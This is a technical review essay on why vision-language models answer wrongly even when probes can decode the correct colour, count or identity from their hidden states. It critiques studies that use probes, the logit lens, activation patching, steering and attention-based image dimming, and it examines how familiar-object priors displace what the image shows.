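Veikherman and colleagues' attribute probe reads only the visual tokens inside a box that a person drew around the object, while the model gets the words "traffic light" and has to find the object itself. The researchers count picking up the colour of the wrong object as a failure to use the evidence, so the box does not invalidate their rate. But the rate doesn't separate failing to find the traffic light from failing to use its colour after finding it. Fu and colleagues' matching readout has the same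 advantage over the model, since it receives the coordinates of all five points.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, measured how much this advantage matters. In one task, Qwen3-VL-8B was shown two images of the same four squiggles in different positions and had to match the marked one. It was right 41% of the time. A probe that read the hidden state at the answer position, without being given any locations, was right 64% of the time. Readouts that compared the annotated regions were right every time, but we can learn little about the model from that score, because the matching squiggles are identical pixel for pixel and these readouts did almost as well on the output of the vision encoder.

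The gap between 41% and 64% is more informative, and it remained when Zhang corrected for the model's preference for certain letters. But the gap almost disappeared on real photographs. When the model had to match parts of objects, as in Fu and colleagues' cat example, it was right 43.8% of the time and the answer-position probe was right 43.3% of the time. A readout of the annotated regions scored about 16 points higher than that probe, so the visual tokens held information about the match that the probe could not decode at the position where the model produces its answer.

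In terms of the clinical theories, the object-part errors look more like a failed search than a failed check, because a check at the answer position would have had little evidence to use. The squiggle errors fit a failed check better. A single rate of "encoded but unused" content doesn't show this difference, and the same may be true for other tasks, such as counting. Zhang cites a study in which models miscounted although the correct number was still linearly decodable.

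### Other ways the rate could be too high

The true colour can get a high rank score even when the visual evidence favours the model's wrong answer. If the lamp is red but the model calls it green, the probe might rank "green" first and "red" second among eleven colours for the tokens on the lamp. "Red" still beats nine of its ten competitors and scores 0.9, which may count as evidence for "red". A stricter test would count an error as a utilization failure only if the probe ranked the true colour above the one the model named.

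Some errors may also be disagreements about words. To shorten the list of options, Veikherman and colleagues merged the dataset's labels, so that silver counts as gray, blond as yellow and wicker as wood. A model that calls blond hair brown is wrong by this standard. The probe can learn these conventions from its training examples, but the prompt only lists the options, so errors of this kind would look as if the model had failed to use evidence it had.

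The lower bound assumes that when evidence is missing from an original photograph, the probe returns "no evidence" at least as often as it does when noise covers the object. The researchers call this the probe-dominance assumption, and it could fail for objects with a typical colour. The visual tokens for a fire engine might favour "red" because the two words often occur together, even if the model had lost the colour itself. Noise would remove this false signal by hiding the fire engine as well as its colour, so the probe would return "no evidence" more often for the noisy image.

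In the invented example, suppose the probe correctly returns "no evidence" for only 60%, rather than 80%, of the errors in which the correct content is missing. The missing share could then be as high as 0.20/0.60, or a third, and μ could be as low as 0.67, below the supposed lower bound of 0.75. The danger is smaller for objects that look unusual. If a model calls a brown banana yellow, word association would bias the probe towards "yellow" rather than the true colour.

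The lower bound also depends on the amount of noise in the images. Veikherman and colleagues used 30%, at which people can still recognise the object. With 90%, the formula would have given a lower bound of about 85% for LLaVA, because the probe found almost nothing in those images. More noise raises the bound only by requiring the probe to be more reliable when evidence is missing, so 30% was the cautious choice.

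Veikherman and colleagues tested only two models, each with about seven billion parameters, on questions about colour, material and shape. They removed images in which several objects of the same type had different attributes. They note that questions about spatial relations and counting would need a different kind of probe, since finding a cat and a dog does not establish which is on the left. Their rates may not hold for captions, medical images or VLMs in general.

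### Errors of recognition and knowledge

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev et al., 2026) sorts errors on questions that require both recognising something and knowing a fact about it, such as where a pictured moth is native. The study tested four open models on roughly 7,000 questions on celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals, after removing every question that any of the models could answer when given a white image instead of the picture.

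The researchers first tested whether the model recognized what was in the picture. For a picture of a Pale Tussock Moth, a model passed if it answered "yes" when asked whether the picture showed that moth and "no" to three other names of the same general type. If it passed but had answered the original question wrongly, the researchers asked that question again with the moth's name included. A correct answer the second time meant that the model had the fact but had not recalled it from the picture. If the answer was wrong again, the researchers counted the fact as unknown to the model.

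| Outcome, as a share of all questions | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Not recognised | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognised, fact recalled only with the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognised, fact unknown | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

The ranges cover the four models. They imply that failed recognition accounted for between 7% and 31% of the errors. Missing knowledge was usually the largest category, which a scheme with only "encoded" and "unused" does not include. The middle row most closely matches the retrieval failures described in the clinical theories, because a better cue, the name, leads to the right answer.

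The recognition test can understate or overstate what a model perceived. One model placed Mukden Palace in Beijing and, when asked, said that the picture showed the Forbidden City. It may have encoded the building well but matched it to the wrong name, which is more a gap in knowledge than in vision. The test's wrong names were random members of the same group, so a model could also pass with only a rough idea of the species.

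Vo and colleagues also studied failures caused by poor images, by blurring and otherwise degrading pictures until the model could no longer recognise what they showed. A probe on the visual tokens distinguished these failures almost perfectly from failures to recognise things in clear pictures. This result is weak because the probe only needed to detect that an image was degraded. We can learn little from it about cases in which a model misses something in a clear photograph.

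The measured rate depends heavily on how a study defines a perception failure. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026), in which activation patching had no effect on answers, calls an error a perception failure only if the true answer is absent from the middle layers and the wrong answer goes against the model's usual bias. If a model encodes nothing useful and gives its habitual "yes", the study attributes the error to bias, so it will undercount perception failures.

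### When concepts overlap

Perception can also be partly wrong. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* that models confuse objects whose representations overlap. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the researchers averaged the visual tokens covering objects with a given colour and shape, such as purple hearts, and subtracted the average over all tokens. This gave a concept vector for each combination, a direction in the model's activations that represents it. Objects that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than objects that shared neither.

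They then showed the models up to 40 coloured shapes and asked, for example, whether there was a purple heart. For each image, they found the other shape whose vector was most similar to the purple heart's. Accuracy fell as this similarity rose, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the heart was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. When the models reported a purple heart that was not there, the image typically contained shapes like a purple star and a blue heart.

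Overlap in the visual tokens, before the language model processes them, is thus associated with errors. But the correlations are between averages over groups of images, which are less noisy than individual answers. Overlap also does not prove that the content was lost, since a probe can often separate similar vectors. Savietto and colleagues did not test whether the true combination could be decoded for the images that the models got wrong. Their results fit a weak or ambiguous encoding, which a yes-or-no measure such as φ must count as either present or absent.

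The same study gives a reason for caution about probes, because a direction that a probe uses to tell colours apart may not affect the model's answer. The researchers used steering to try to change the colour that a model reported in ordinary photographs. Steering with the averaged vectors worked 84.7 to 95.7% of the time, making Qwen describe a red rose as blue, for example. Steering with directions taken from trained probes worked 61.1% of the time in InternVL and only 3.7% in Qwen and Gemma.

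### Losses at the connector and repairs in the language model

Fu and colleagues found that visual features survive the connector, but Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) report substantial damage there in *Lost in Embeddings*. They found that 40 to 60% of an image's nearest neighbours, the images most similar to it, differed before and after the connector. When they tried to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output, the patches they reconstructed poorly tended to be those that mattered in questions the models got wrong.

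The two results are compatible. Changed neighbours show that the connector rearranges the representations, but they don't show that it deletes information, and the tasks that Fu and colleagues chose may depend on features that the connector preserves well. The reconstruction result is better evidence that information is lost, and it suggests that at least some wrong answers begin before the language model.

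A poor visual token may still become useful later. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied how well LLaVA-type models identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. They applied the logit lens to the visual tokens on the ear and recorded how highly "ear" ranked, using the score

$$1-\frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log(\text{vocabulary size})}$$

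In a vocabulary of 32,000 words, 8th place gives a score of 0.80, which is roughly what the models averaged or exceeded.

Takishita and colleagues then cut the attention links between the ear and the rest of the picture. Cutting them only in the language model lowered the score slightly, so the encoder had already supplied most of the context needed to identify the ear. Cutting them in both the encoder and the language model made the score collapse. When the links were cut only in the encoder, the language model recovered most of the loss. The larger LLaVA model recovered more than the smaller ones, and the word "ear" rose in the rankings at later layers than usual.

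The recovery was incomplete. In the larger model, cutting the links in the last six of the encoder's 24 layers made almost no difference, but cutting them in the last 18, which left only the first six intact, did about as much harm as cutting them in all 24. This points to the middle layers as the ones that extract something the language model cannot rebuild, although the researchers conclude that the first six do.

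A probe at the language model's input could therefore miss content that becomes decodable a few layers later, and so overcount encoding failures. But the language model may also have identified the ear from its surroundings. Takishita and colleagues excluded images in which a model named the animal even when a mask covered it. They did not rule out that a model could infer an ear from its position beside a cat's head. If a probe reads "ear" from such a token, the content is correct, but some of it may have come from the model's knowledge of what cats usually look like.

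## Whether the model uses the content that can be read from it

A hidden state can contain the right answer and still have no effect on what the model writes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed this in a small vision model they trained to count shapes. In its final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from a patch containing a single shape. But when they replaced that patch's hidden state with one from an image with a different count, the answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly, yet swapping the hidden state of one shape could change the answer from one to two. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the final layers, a separate summary token has already collected the information the model needs to answer.

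A model uses some content if changing that content would change its answer, or at least the probabilities behind the answer. When the answer is wrong, the correct content may have had no influence, or something else may have outweighed its influence. Probes cannot distinguish these cases. Two studies from 2026 tried to do so by changing hidden states. One concludes that the right answer in the middle layers has no influence on the output, whereas the other concludes that strengthening it improves the output. In both studies, the result depended largely on the design of the intervention.

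### The encoded answer signal

*Encoded but Disconnected*, by Genpei Zhang, examines 200 wrong answers each from LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The questions come from the hardest part of POPE, where the absent objects are ones that often accompany what the picture shows. Zhang applies the logit lens at the last position of the prompt. A wrong answer carries the "encoded answer signal" if the true answer is the top word in at least one layer of a middle range:

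$$\exists\,\ell\in[\ell_{\min},\ell_{\max}]:\quad \arg\max\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\phi(h^{(\ell)})\right)=y^{*}$$

Here h is the hidden state at layer ℓ, φ is the model's final normalisation step, W_U is its output layer and y* is the true answer. The range covers 13 layers in LLaVA, 12 in Qwen and 21 in InternVL3. The signal appeared in 74.5% of LLaVA's errors, 91.0% of Qwen's and 68.5% of InternVL3's.

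The study sorts the errors into three classes. Each model supposedly favours one answer, "yes" for LLaVA and "no" for the other two, and an error in that direction counts as a "prior-override" whether or not the middle layers carry the signal. Any other error is "encoded-but-disconnected" if they do and a "perception failure" if they do not.

### Could a constant "yes" produce the signal?

On a yes/no question, any layer that disagrees with a wrong final answer must favour the right one. The signal therefore shows only that at least one of 12 to 21 layers favoured the other word. If the middle layers favoured "yes" for every picture, including a blank one, every wrong "no" would carry the signal and no wrong "yes" would. The study reports almost exactly this split, with the signal present in 95 to 100% of the wrong "no" answers and fewer than 5% of the wrong "yes" answers.

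The logit lens is prone to such errors. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it systematically gives some words more probability than the final layer does. There is also little reason to expect earlier layers to be more accurate. When *Spotlight and Shadow* (2026) decoded POPE answers from each layer of LLaVA-1.5, the error rate was highest in the shallow layers, at 60.87%, and generally fell with depth.

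However, the reported split does not match the number of errors of each kind calculated from the study's own class counts.

| Model | Wrong "no" | Wrong "yes" | Wrong "yes" with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 148 | 52 | about 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 158 | 42 | 18 |
| InternVL3-8B | 84 | 116 | 16 |

The LLaVA figure of about 1 follows from the overall rate of 74.5% and fits the split. For Qwen and InternVL3, the shares of wrong "yes" answers with the signal are 43% and 14%, well above 5%. The counts also conflict with the overall rates the study reports, which are 91.0% for Qwen and 68.5% for InternVL3. Even if every wrong "no" had the signal, those rates would be at most 88% and 50%.

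A second set of counts, from the study's repair experiments, matches Qwen's 91.0% exactly and is compatible with InternVL3's 68.5%. But it differs on their wrong "yes" answers, putting the signal in 57% of Qwen's and 50% of InternVL3's. According to the study, the class sizes depend on the range of layers each script used. That may account for the discrepancies, but it also means that the size of the signal depends on which layers an analyst chooses.

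A constant "yes" could thus produce nearly all of the signal in LLaVA. In the other two models it could produce between about 59% and 90%, depending on the counts used. The remaining cases require a middle layer to favour "no". A "no" there might reflect real evidence that the object is absent, or a reading that switches between the two words from layer to layer. A simple control would be to apply the same reading to pictures for which the model correctly answers "no". If the middle layers favour "yes" there too, the signal carries little information about the picture.

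Questions with more than two possible answers are less exposed to this problem. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B which numbered dot a line would hit. In the lens output, the correct digit, "1", ranked highest in layers 35 to 45, with a peak probability of 0.40 to 0.50. Later layers replaced it with answers centred on "5", which is also what people tend to report. When the model instead had to complete "The number five is the", "5" ranked highest from the middle layers on, so the lens does not return "1" for every text. This control changed the wording but not the correct digit. A stronger one would move the line so that a different dot was correct.

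### Two repairs that depend on known labels

*Encoded but Disconnected* also offers two repairs as evidence that its error classes are real. For LLaVA, the repair adds the logit-lens reading from layer 12 to the final scores z before the model picks a word:

$$\hat y=\arg\max\left(z+\alpha\,W_U\,\phi(h^{(12)})\right)$$

With α set to 1, this repair corrected 122 of 142 encoded-but-disconnected errors, 6 of 7 perception failures and none of 51 prior-overrides. For Qwen and InternVL3, the repair adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to say yes when in doubt. It corrected 31 of Qwen's 158 prior-overrides and 19 of InternVL3's 89, but almost none of their other errors.

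Both repairs push the model towards "yes". LLaVA's first two classes consist entirely of wrong "no" answers, and so do the prior-overrides of the other two models. A push towards "yes" can correct those errors but not a wrong "yes", so the results would look much the same if the classes reflected only the direction of the mistake. When α was 2, LLaVA's repair corrected every wrong "no" but still no wrong "yes". Adding a large constant in favour of "yes" would do the same.

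The repairs also rely on labels available only to someone who knows the right answers. Anyone who knows that a yes/no answer is wrong can correct it by reversing it. The study reports that neither repair raises accuracy on the whole benchmark, and it does not present them as a usable method. A classifier that predicts the class from internal features could in principle replace the labels, but it was right for only 68.0% of Qwen's errors, while assigning every error to the largest class would have been right for 79.0%.

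Even which answer each model favours is uncertain. LLaVA supposedly favours "yes", but 148 of its 200 errors were "no" answers. InternVL3 supposedly favours "no", but more than half of its errors were "yes" answers. *VaPR* (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL both leaned towards "yes" on NaturalBench.

### The patching test and its donors

The study's main claim is that the encoded answer does not influence the output. To test this, Zhang paired a question the model had answered wrongly with a "donor", another picture and question it had answered correctly. Zhang copied the donor's hidden state at one layer and one position into the failed run and let the model finish. The position was the first token of the sequence, the last visual token or the last token of the prompt. The patch counted as a success if the wrong answer became right.

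| Model | Answers corrected | Upper 95% limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 of 50 | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 of 44 | 8.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | at most 1 of 50 | 10.6% |

The InternVL3 row gives the best result across all combinations of layer and position. All three limits are above the study's 5% threshold for an effect, so a small effect remains possible.

A finer test patched one attention head at a time, an attention head being one of several units in a layer that each collect information from other positions. The study reports that none of the 12,600 patched runs on Qwen corrected the answer, although an appendix mentions one that did. The extent of the search is unclear, because the listed numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs multiply to 100,800 runs.

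The choice of donors is a more serious problem. Zhang used only donors whose true answer differed from that of the failed question. Suppose a picture contains a chair and the model says "no" when asked about it. The donor must then be a case in which the model correctly said "no". If the copied hidden state fully controlled the output, the patched model would say "no" again, and Zhang would count the patch as a failure. This applies to every pair of yes/no questions, so the test would show no effect on them even if the middle layers completely determined the answer.

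The rule was there because a donor that carries "yes" might impose its own answer, which would not show that the failed run's own "yes" had any influence. But such a result would at least show that the model reads its answer from that layer and position. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses this more informative design. It copies activations in both directions between runs in which a model reports an object's unusual colour and runs in which it gives the typical one, then counts how often the top answer switches to the donor's.

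Patching at the first token could not have worked either, because the causal mask makes its hidden state the same in the donor and failed runs.

### One attention head in InternVL3

Head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3 was the exception to the null result. Patching it at the last position corrected 13 of 50 wrong answers, and 16 of 50 in a second sample. Using a different head from the same layer corrected none, so the effect depends on which head is used.

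The head probably does not carry the answer. Random noise of the same size corrected 7 of the 50 answers in the second sample, and replacing the head's output with zeros corrected 5. The difference between the real patch and the noise was not quite significant (p = 0.056). The donors also carried the wrong answer, so they could not have supplied the right one. The head gave 96% of its attention to its own position and 0.3% to the visual tokens, and its output did not directly favour "yes" or "no". Disturbing this head may change answers that were already almost evenly balanced between "yes" and "no".

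*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution. As its title indicates, a head can be necessary for a behaviour and contain readable information even when copying its activations into another prompt does not reproduce the behaviour.

### What a patching null leaves open

Even with better donors, a null result would not have been conclusive, partly because the visual information may be somewhere other than the patched position. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* copied hidden states from a model's run on, for example, a yellow banana into its run on a blue one. Copying only the last position changed the answer from the visible colour to the typical one in 0 to 1% of cases, while copying every position did so in 60 to 84%.

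The second figure is weaker evidence than a partial patch can give, because replacing every hidden state at a layer amounts to running the donor's computation from there on. Copying only the image positions changed 51 to 84% of answers, while copying only the text positions changed at most 2%, so most of the colour information had evidently not yet left the image tokens at the layers tested. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports a similar result for counts, which depended on all the image tokens together through roughly the first 15 layers. A patch at one position would miss both the colour and the count information.

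Another reason is that components can depend on or duplicate each other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes restoring a component in a failed run from breaking it in a successful one. Suppose a model outputs "red" only if one component finds the traffic light and another supplies its colour. Restoring either one alone has no effect, but breaking either one removes the answer. If two components each supply the colour independently, breaking one has no effect and restoring one is enough. Some components also take over when a researcher disables another, and in one study these backups compensated for about 70% of the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a copied hidden state may be incompatible with the rest of the run it is copied into.

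Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, found many influential components on the same part of POPE, and one of their five models was also InternVL3-8B. They added heavy noise to all the visual tokens, then restored one attention or feed-forward block at a time from the run without noise. They measured the gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers, which can reveal effects too small to change the answer. Restoring a group of related blocks together had, on average, about a third of the sum of their separate effects, so the blocks overlap heavily.

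When the model had wrongly said "yes", blocks that normally support the right answer pushed towards the wrong one. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model's non-visual tendencies had redirected the visual evidence, which was neither weak nor missing. However, the experiment's design partly guarantees this pattern, because the restored blocks came from a run that had itself ended in the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also chose blocks that had a larger effect when the model was right. The experiment is better evidence that the blocks influence answers than that they contained correct information when the model erred.

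### Three probes for counting

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, come closer to showing that a model uses its encoded content. They tested two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models on generated pictures of one to nine simple shapes and on the real photographs in CountBench. At each layer, they trained three probes on the hidden state of the last text token. The true-count probe predicts how many objects there are, the output-count probe predicts the number the model will give, and the error probe predicts whether that number is wrong.

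Most types of true-count probe scored above 80% on F1, a measure that combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right. They did best at earlier layers than output-count probes, which peaked near the end. These scores include pictures that the models counted correctly, but InternVL2-1B was right on only about a quarter of the generated pictures. If F1 is close to accuracy here, as one would expect when all counts are equally common, the true count could be decoded for roughly 70% or more of its errors. The probes had the advantage of training on hundreds of similar pictures.

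The researchers then asked whether the true-count and output-count probes read the same directions in the hidden states. For each probe they extracted the k main directions from its weights, as the columns of a matrix U, and computed

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i,\qquad \rho_i=\sigma_i\!\left(U_{\text{true}}^{\top}U_{\text{output}}\right)$$

The σ are singular values, which measure how closely the two sets of directions can be matched. A score of 1 means the probes read the same directions, and 0 means their directions are at right angles. Linear probes showed partial alignment, but the two nonlinear types scored close to 0. El-Shangiti and colleagues interpret this as a misalignment between the count a model encodes and the count it gives.

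A low score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two random sets of nine directions in a 2,000-dimensional space would score only about 0.06. Two probes trained on the same target could also score low if the hidden state contained several copies of the count and each probe read a different one. Comparing true-count probes trained from different starting weights would show how much of the misalignment comes from the mismatch between the two counts.

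### Steering with the answer in hand

To test whether the true-count direction affects the output, El-Shangiti and colleagues steered InternVL2-1B, the only model they used for this experiment. They took the true-count probe's weights w for the correct count y and for the model's own answer ŷ, and added the difference to the hidden state x:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\alpha\,\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{n}}\,d,\qquad d=\frac{w_y-w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y-w_{\hat y}\rVert}$$

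Here n is the number of dimensions and α sets the strength of the steering. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on pictures with mixed colours and shapes, and by 6 to 8 percentage points on two other sets of pictures. Steering in a random direction never raised accuracy and usually lowered it.

The formula contains y, the correct answer. If a picture shows seven circles and the model outputs "five", the researchers look up the correct count and push the hidden state from "five" towards "seven". The added vector would be the same if the model had encoded no count for that picture. A higher score therefore proves that this direction can change the output, but not that the model had stored a seven and was not using it.

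The random direction is a weak control because it contains no information about any count. A better control would steer the model towards "three" on the same picture. If this changed the output to "three" just as easily, the direction would be a general way to set the output. Replacing y with the true-count probe's prediction would test the stored count itself, because the only information about the count would then come from the model's hidden state.

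The formula also leaves the treatment of correct answers unclear. When y and ŷ are equal, the difference is zero and there is no direction to steer in. If the researchers had left those pictures alone, accuracy could not have fallen below its starting level, but at high strengths it did. The changes were also large. InternVL2-1B's hidden states have about 900 dimensions, so an α of 30, near the middle of the range tested, adds a vector as long as the hidden state. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that an intervention can shift the output through a normally dormant pathway. Large changes make this more likely.

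### Re-prompting when a probe detects an error

El-Shangiti and colleagues also developed a correction method that does not need the true answer at test time. An error detector uses the hidden state after the model's first answer. Two of its four versions flag an error when the true-count and output-count probes give different counts. If the estimated probability of an error is at least one half, they ask the model again, repeating its answer and adding, "That's definitely wrong. The correct count should be:". The table compares this method with asking again about every picture and with asking again about the same number of pictures chosen at random.

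| Model and pictures | First answer | Ask again about all | About a random subset | About flagged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-4B, mixed colours and shapes | 34.6% | 50.9% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| InternVL2-1B, mixed colours and shapes | 26.5% | 23.5% | 24.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one colour, mixed shapes | 67.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, CountBench | 79.9% | 89.0% | 81.1% | 88.6% |

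The largest gain, in the first row, was 15.6 points, compared with an average of 5.3 across all models and sets of pictures. In that row, asking again about every picture worked slightly better than using the detector, so most of the gain came from the second prompt. The detector was much more useful for InternVL2-1B, where asking again about every picture lowered accuracy but asking again only about flagged pictures raised it.

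The detector's F1 for InternVL2-1B was above 90%, but the model was wrong so often that a detector that always predicted an error would score about 85%. A detector can also succeed by recognising difficult pictures. The researchers suspect that the detectors they trained on the vision encoder do this, since pictures with many objects look different and produce more errors. Detectors trained on the language model could use the same shortcut.

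A corrected answer does not show that the model retrieved a stored count, either. The second prompt rules out one number, and if most miscounts were off by one, choosing a neighbouring number at random would correct half of them. For InternVL2-4B, in the first row, the second prompt corrected only about a quarter of the errors that the detector flagged. The model also still has the image and may count again. Veikherman and colleagues' attention test, which corrected more errors when their probe had found evidence, is more relevant to whether the model uses the content, because it relates the corrections to what is in individual pictures.

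### What would establish use

A direct test would remove the true content from the hidden states and check whether the answer changes, but the content is hard to remove. Jiang worked with small sequence models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, and first deleted the single direction that a probe had found. A newly trained probe recovered the information almost perfectly from what was left.

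A hidden state may contain the same value twice, as (y, y). If a probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves the second. If the model also reads the first copy, its accuracy falls sharply even though the information is still there. If the model reads the second copy, its accuracy doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

Jiang keeps removing directions until no new linear probe does better than chance, then compares the resulting drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, accuracy fell by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with less than 3% for random directions. The method can still miss information that only a nonlinear probe can read.

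When a VLM answers wrongly, researchers could measure the probability it assigns to the true answer. Suppose a model calls a red light green but gives "red" a probability of 35%. If removing the evidence for red from the visual tokens lowers that to 10%, the model was using the evidence, but something else outweighed it. If the probability stays at 35%, either the evidence had no influence or a backup mechanism compensated for the loss. Copying in evidence from a picture of a yellow light would help distinguish these two explanations, provided the patch covered every position that carries the colour. If "yellow" became more likely, the model would be using the colour information at those positions.

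*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment on correct answers, using a model that counted black stones perfectly within its training range. Hiding the visual tokens of one to four stones from the model lowered its count by exactly the number hidden almost every time. The researchers did not have to supply the right answer. The same experiment would be informative on pictures that a model miscounts. If a model is shown seven stones, answers "five", and then answers "four" once one stone is hidden, its answer depends on that stone even though the total is wrong. If it still answers "five" whichever stone the researchers hide, the seven that a probe can read probably plays little part in the answer.

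## Why the typical answer can displace what the image shows

A model may answer "green" for several reasons even when its visual tokens contain evidence for "red". It may locate the right part of the image but make little use of it, or the image may fail to activate knowledge stored in the model. Stored knowledge may also outweigh what the image shows, or the model may be unable to turn the visual information into words. The usual explanation is a language prior, because the wrong answer is so often the typical one, but any of these problems can produce a typical answer.

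### Attending to the right place

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, tested whether models attend to the relevant part of an image when they answer wrongly. They used questions about documents, receipts and photographs containing text, for which people had drawn boxes around the evidence. They scored each layer by the probability that a visual token inside the box received more attention than one outside it, where 0.5 is chance. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average over all 32 layers was 0.84, and the best four layers, all near the middle, averaged 0.92. The figures for Gemma 3 4B were 0.65 and 0.80.

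The deeper layers gave more attention to the evidence than to the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues report average attention per layer, not the share of wrong answers in which this happened, so their result can't be compared directly with Veikherman and colleagues' 70 to 84%.

Attention weights are weak evidence of perception because they measure where a position collects information from, but not what it collects. A model that misreads an 8 on a receipt as a 3 may still attend to the right digit. The weights also don't show whether later layers use that information. Liu and colleagues note that attention may miss part of how a model locates evidence.

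Their second experiment tests use more directly. They took the attention map from the best layers, smoothed it, and dimmed the parts of the image that received little attention:

$$\hat I=\bigl(\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,e\bigr)\,I$$

Here, I is the brightness of a pixel and e is its attention score. With α at 0.5, a pixel with a score of zero loses half its brightness. The models then answered from the dimmed image. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose for all eight models, by 5.7 percentage points on average. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, rising from 38.5% to 49.6%.

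We can infer little about unused evidence in LLaVA-NeXT from that largest gain, because its highlights came from another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers ran out of memory when they tried to extract attention from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5. The four Qwen and Gemma models, whose highlights came from their own attention, still gained 5.5 points on average. However, the new prompt also told the models to use only words from the picture, which suits questions whose answers are printed in the image. A vaguer instruction to focus on the relevant evidence changed accuracy by less than one point, but nobody tested the new prompt with the original image. Dimming also gives the encoder a different picture, so some of the gain may come from better encoding.

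### When a picture does not bring up a fact

*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) compared a name and a picture as cues for the same fact. In one condition, the model received a photograph of Stonehenge and a question about the monument that did not name it. In the other, it received an uninformative image, such as random pixels, and a question that named Stonehenge. The researchers kept a question only if the model could identify the object in the picture, answered correctly when it had both picture and name, and failed when it had neither.

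Seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families answered 84.7% of these questions correctly with the name and 42.1% with the picture. The selection exaggerates the gap because the model had already answered every question correctly once with the name in the prompt. But the drop from 100% to 84.7% when the picture was removed suggests that selection accounts for only part of the gap.

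One of the tasks needed no factual memory. The model was shown a handwritten digit and had to complete a sum such as "the digit in the image + 17". It was right 31.3% of the time, compared with 98.7% when the prompt gave the digit as text. It could recognise the digit and do the sum, but often could not do both before producing its first word. The model therefore seems to have difficulty using what it recognises as input to another step. A model could get around this by writing the object's name first. Ashok and colleagues object that this takes extra computation and fails when the description leaves out the object that matters, but their prompts required a direct answer, so they did not measure how much it would help.

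They also applied the logit lens to one of the LLaVA models. When recall succeeded, the eventual answer gained probability earlier in the network than when recall failed. The hidden states were also more similar to those from a run in which the model had both the picture and the name. This evidence is correlational, but it is consistent with the idea that a picture brings up a fact only when the model converts the picture early enough into something like the name.

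In *Does It Fail to See or Fail to Know?* (2026), Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues found the same problem in four newer open models. Even when the models had recognised something, they recalled some facts about it only if the prompt named it.

### Familiar objects with one part changed

In Ashok and colleagues' experiment, the image and the model's knowledge support the same answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tests cases where they conflict, using pictures such as a five-legged puma and an Adidas-like logo with four stripes. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered versions, their accuracy averaged 17.1%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the typical count. The 17.1% average is inflated by one of the seven tasks, which consists of yes/no questions about optical illusions,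 half of them unaltered, so always giving the familiar answer would score 50%. The average for the other six tasks is 11.4%.

The models were right only 23.7% of the time on illusions that the researchers had altered to reverse the right answer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) also found in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* that models often repeat the textbook answer to an illusion even when people can easily see that the right answer has been reversed.

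Asking a direct question did not eliminate the errors. When Vo and colleagues asked models about altered pictures, with questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models correctly answered "no" only 25.1% of the time. By contrast, in Chen and colleagues' study, LLaVA answered "no" when asked about roughly four in ten of the objects it had hallucinated in its captions. A yes/no question may help less when the wrong answer comes from firm knowledge about a recognised object.

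Removing the background from the altered pictures raised accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1% and cut typical answers from 75.7% to 35.1%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the typical answer. But typical answers fell by about twice as much as correct answers rose, so many of them seem to have been replaced by other wrong answers. The strong prior had partly hidden how poorly the models counted these details.

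Another of the seven tasks shows that "language prior" is too narrow a description. The researchers drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, then changed one cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22.4% of the time, and 43.5% of their answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. The grids were newly invented, so the models could not have learned their contents from text, and the expectation must have come from the image.

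Models' tendency to give the typical answer also varies by subject. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 on original and altered pictures in five areas.

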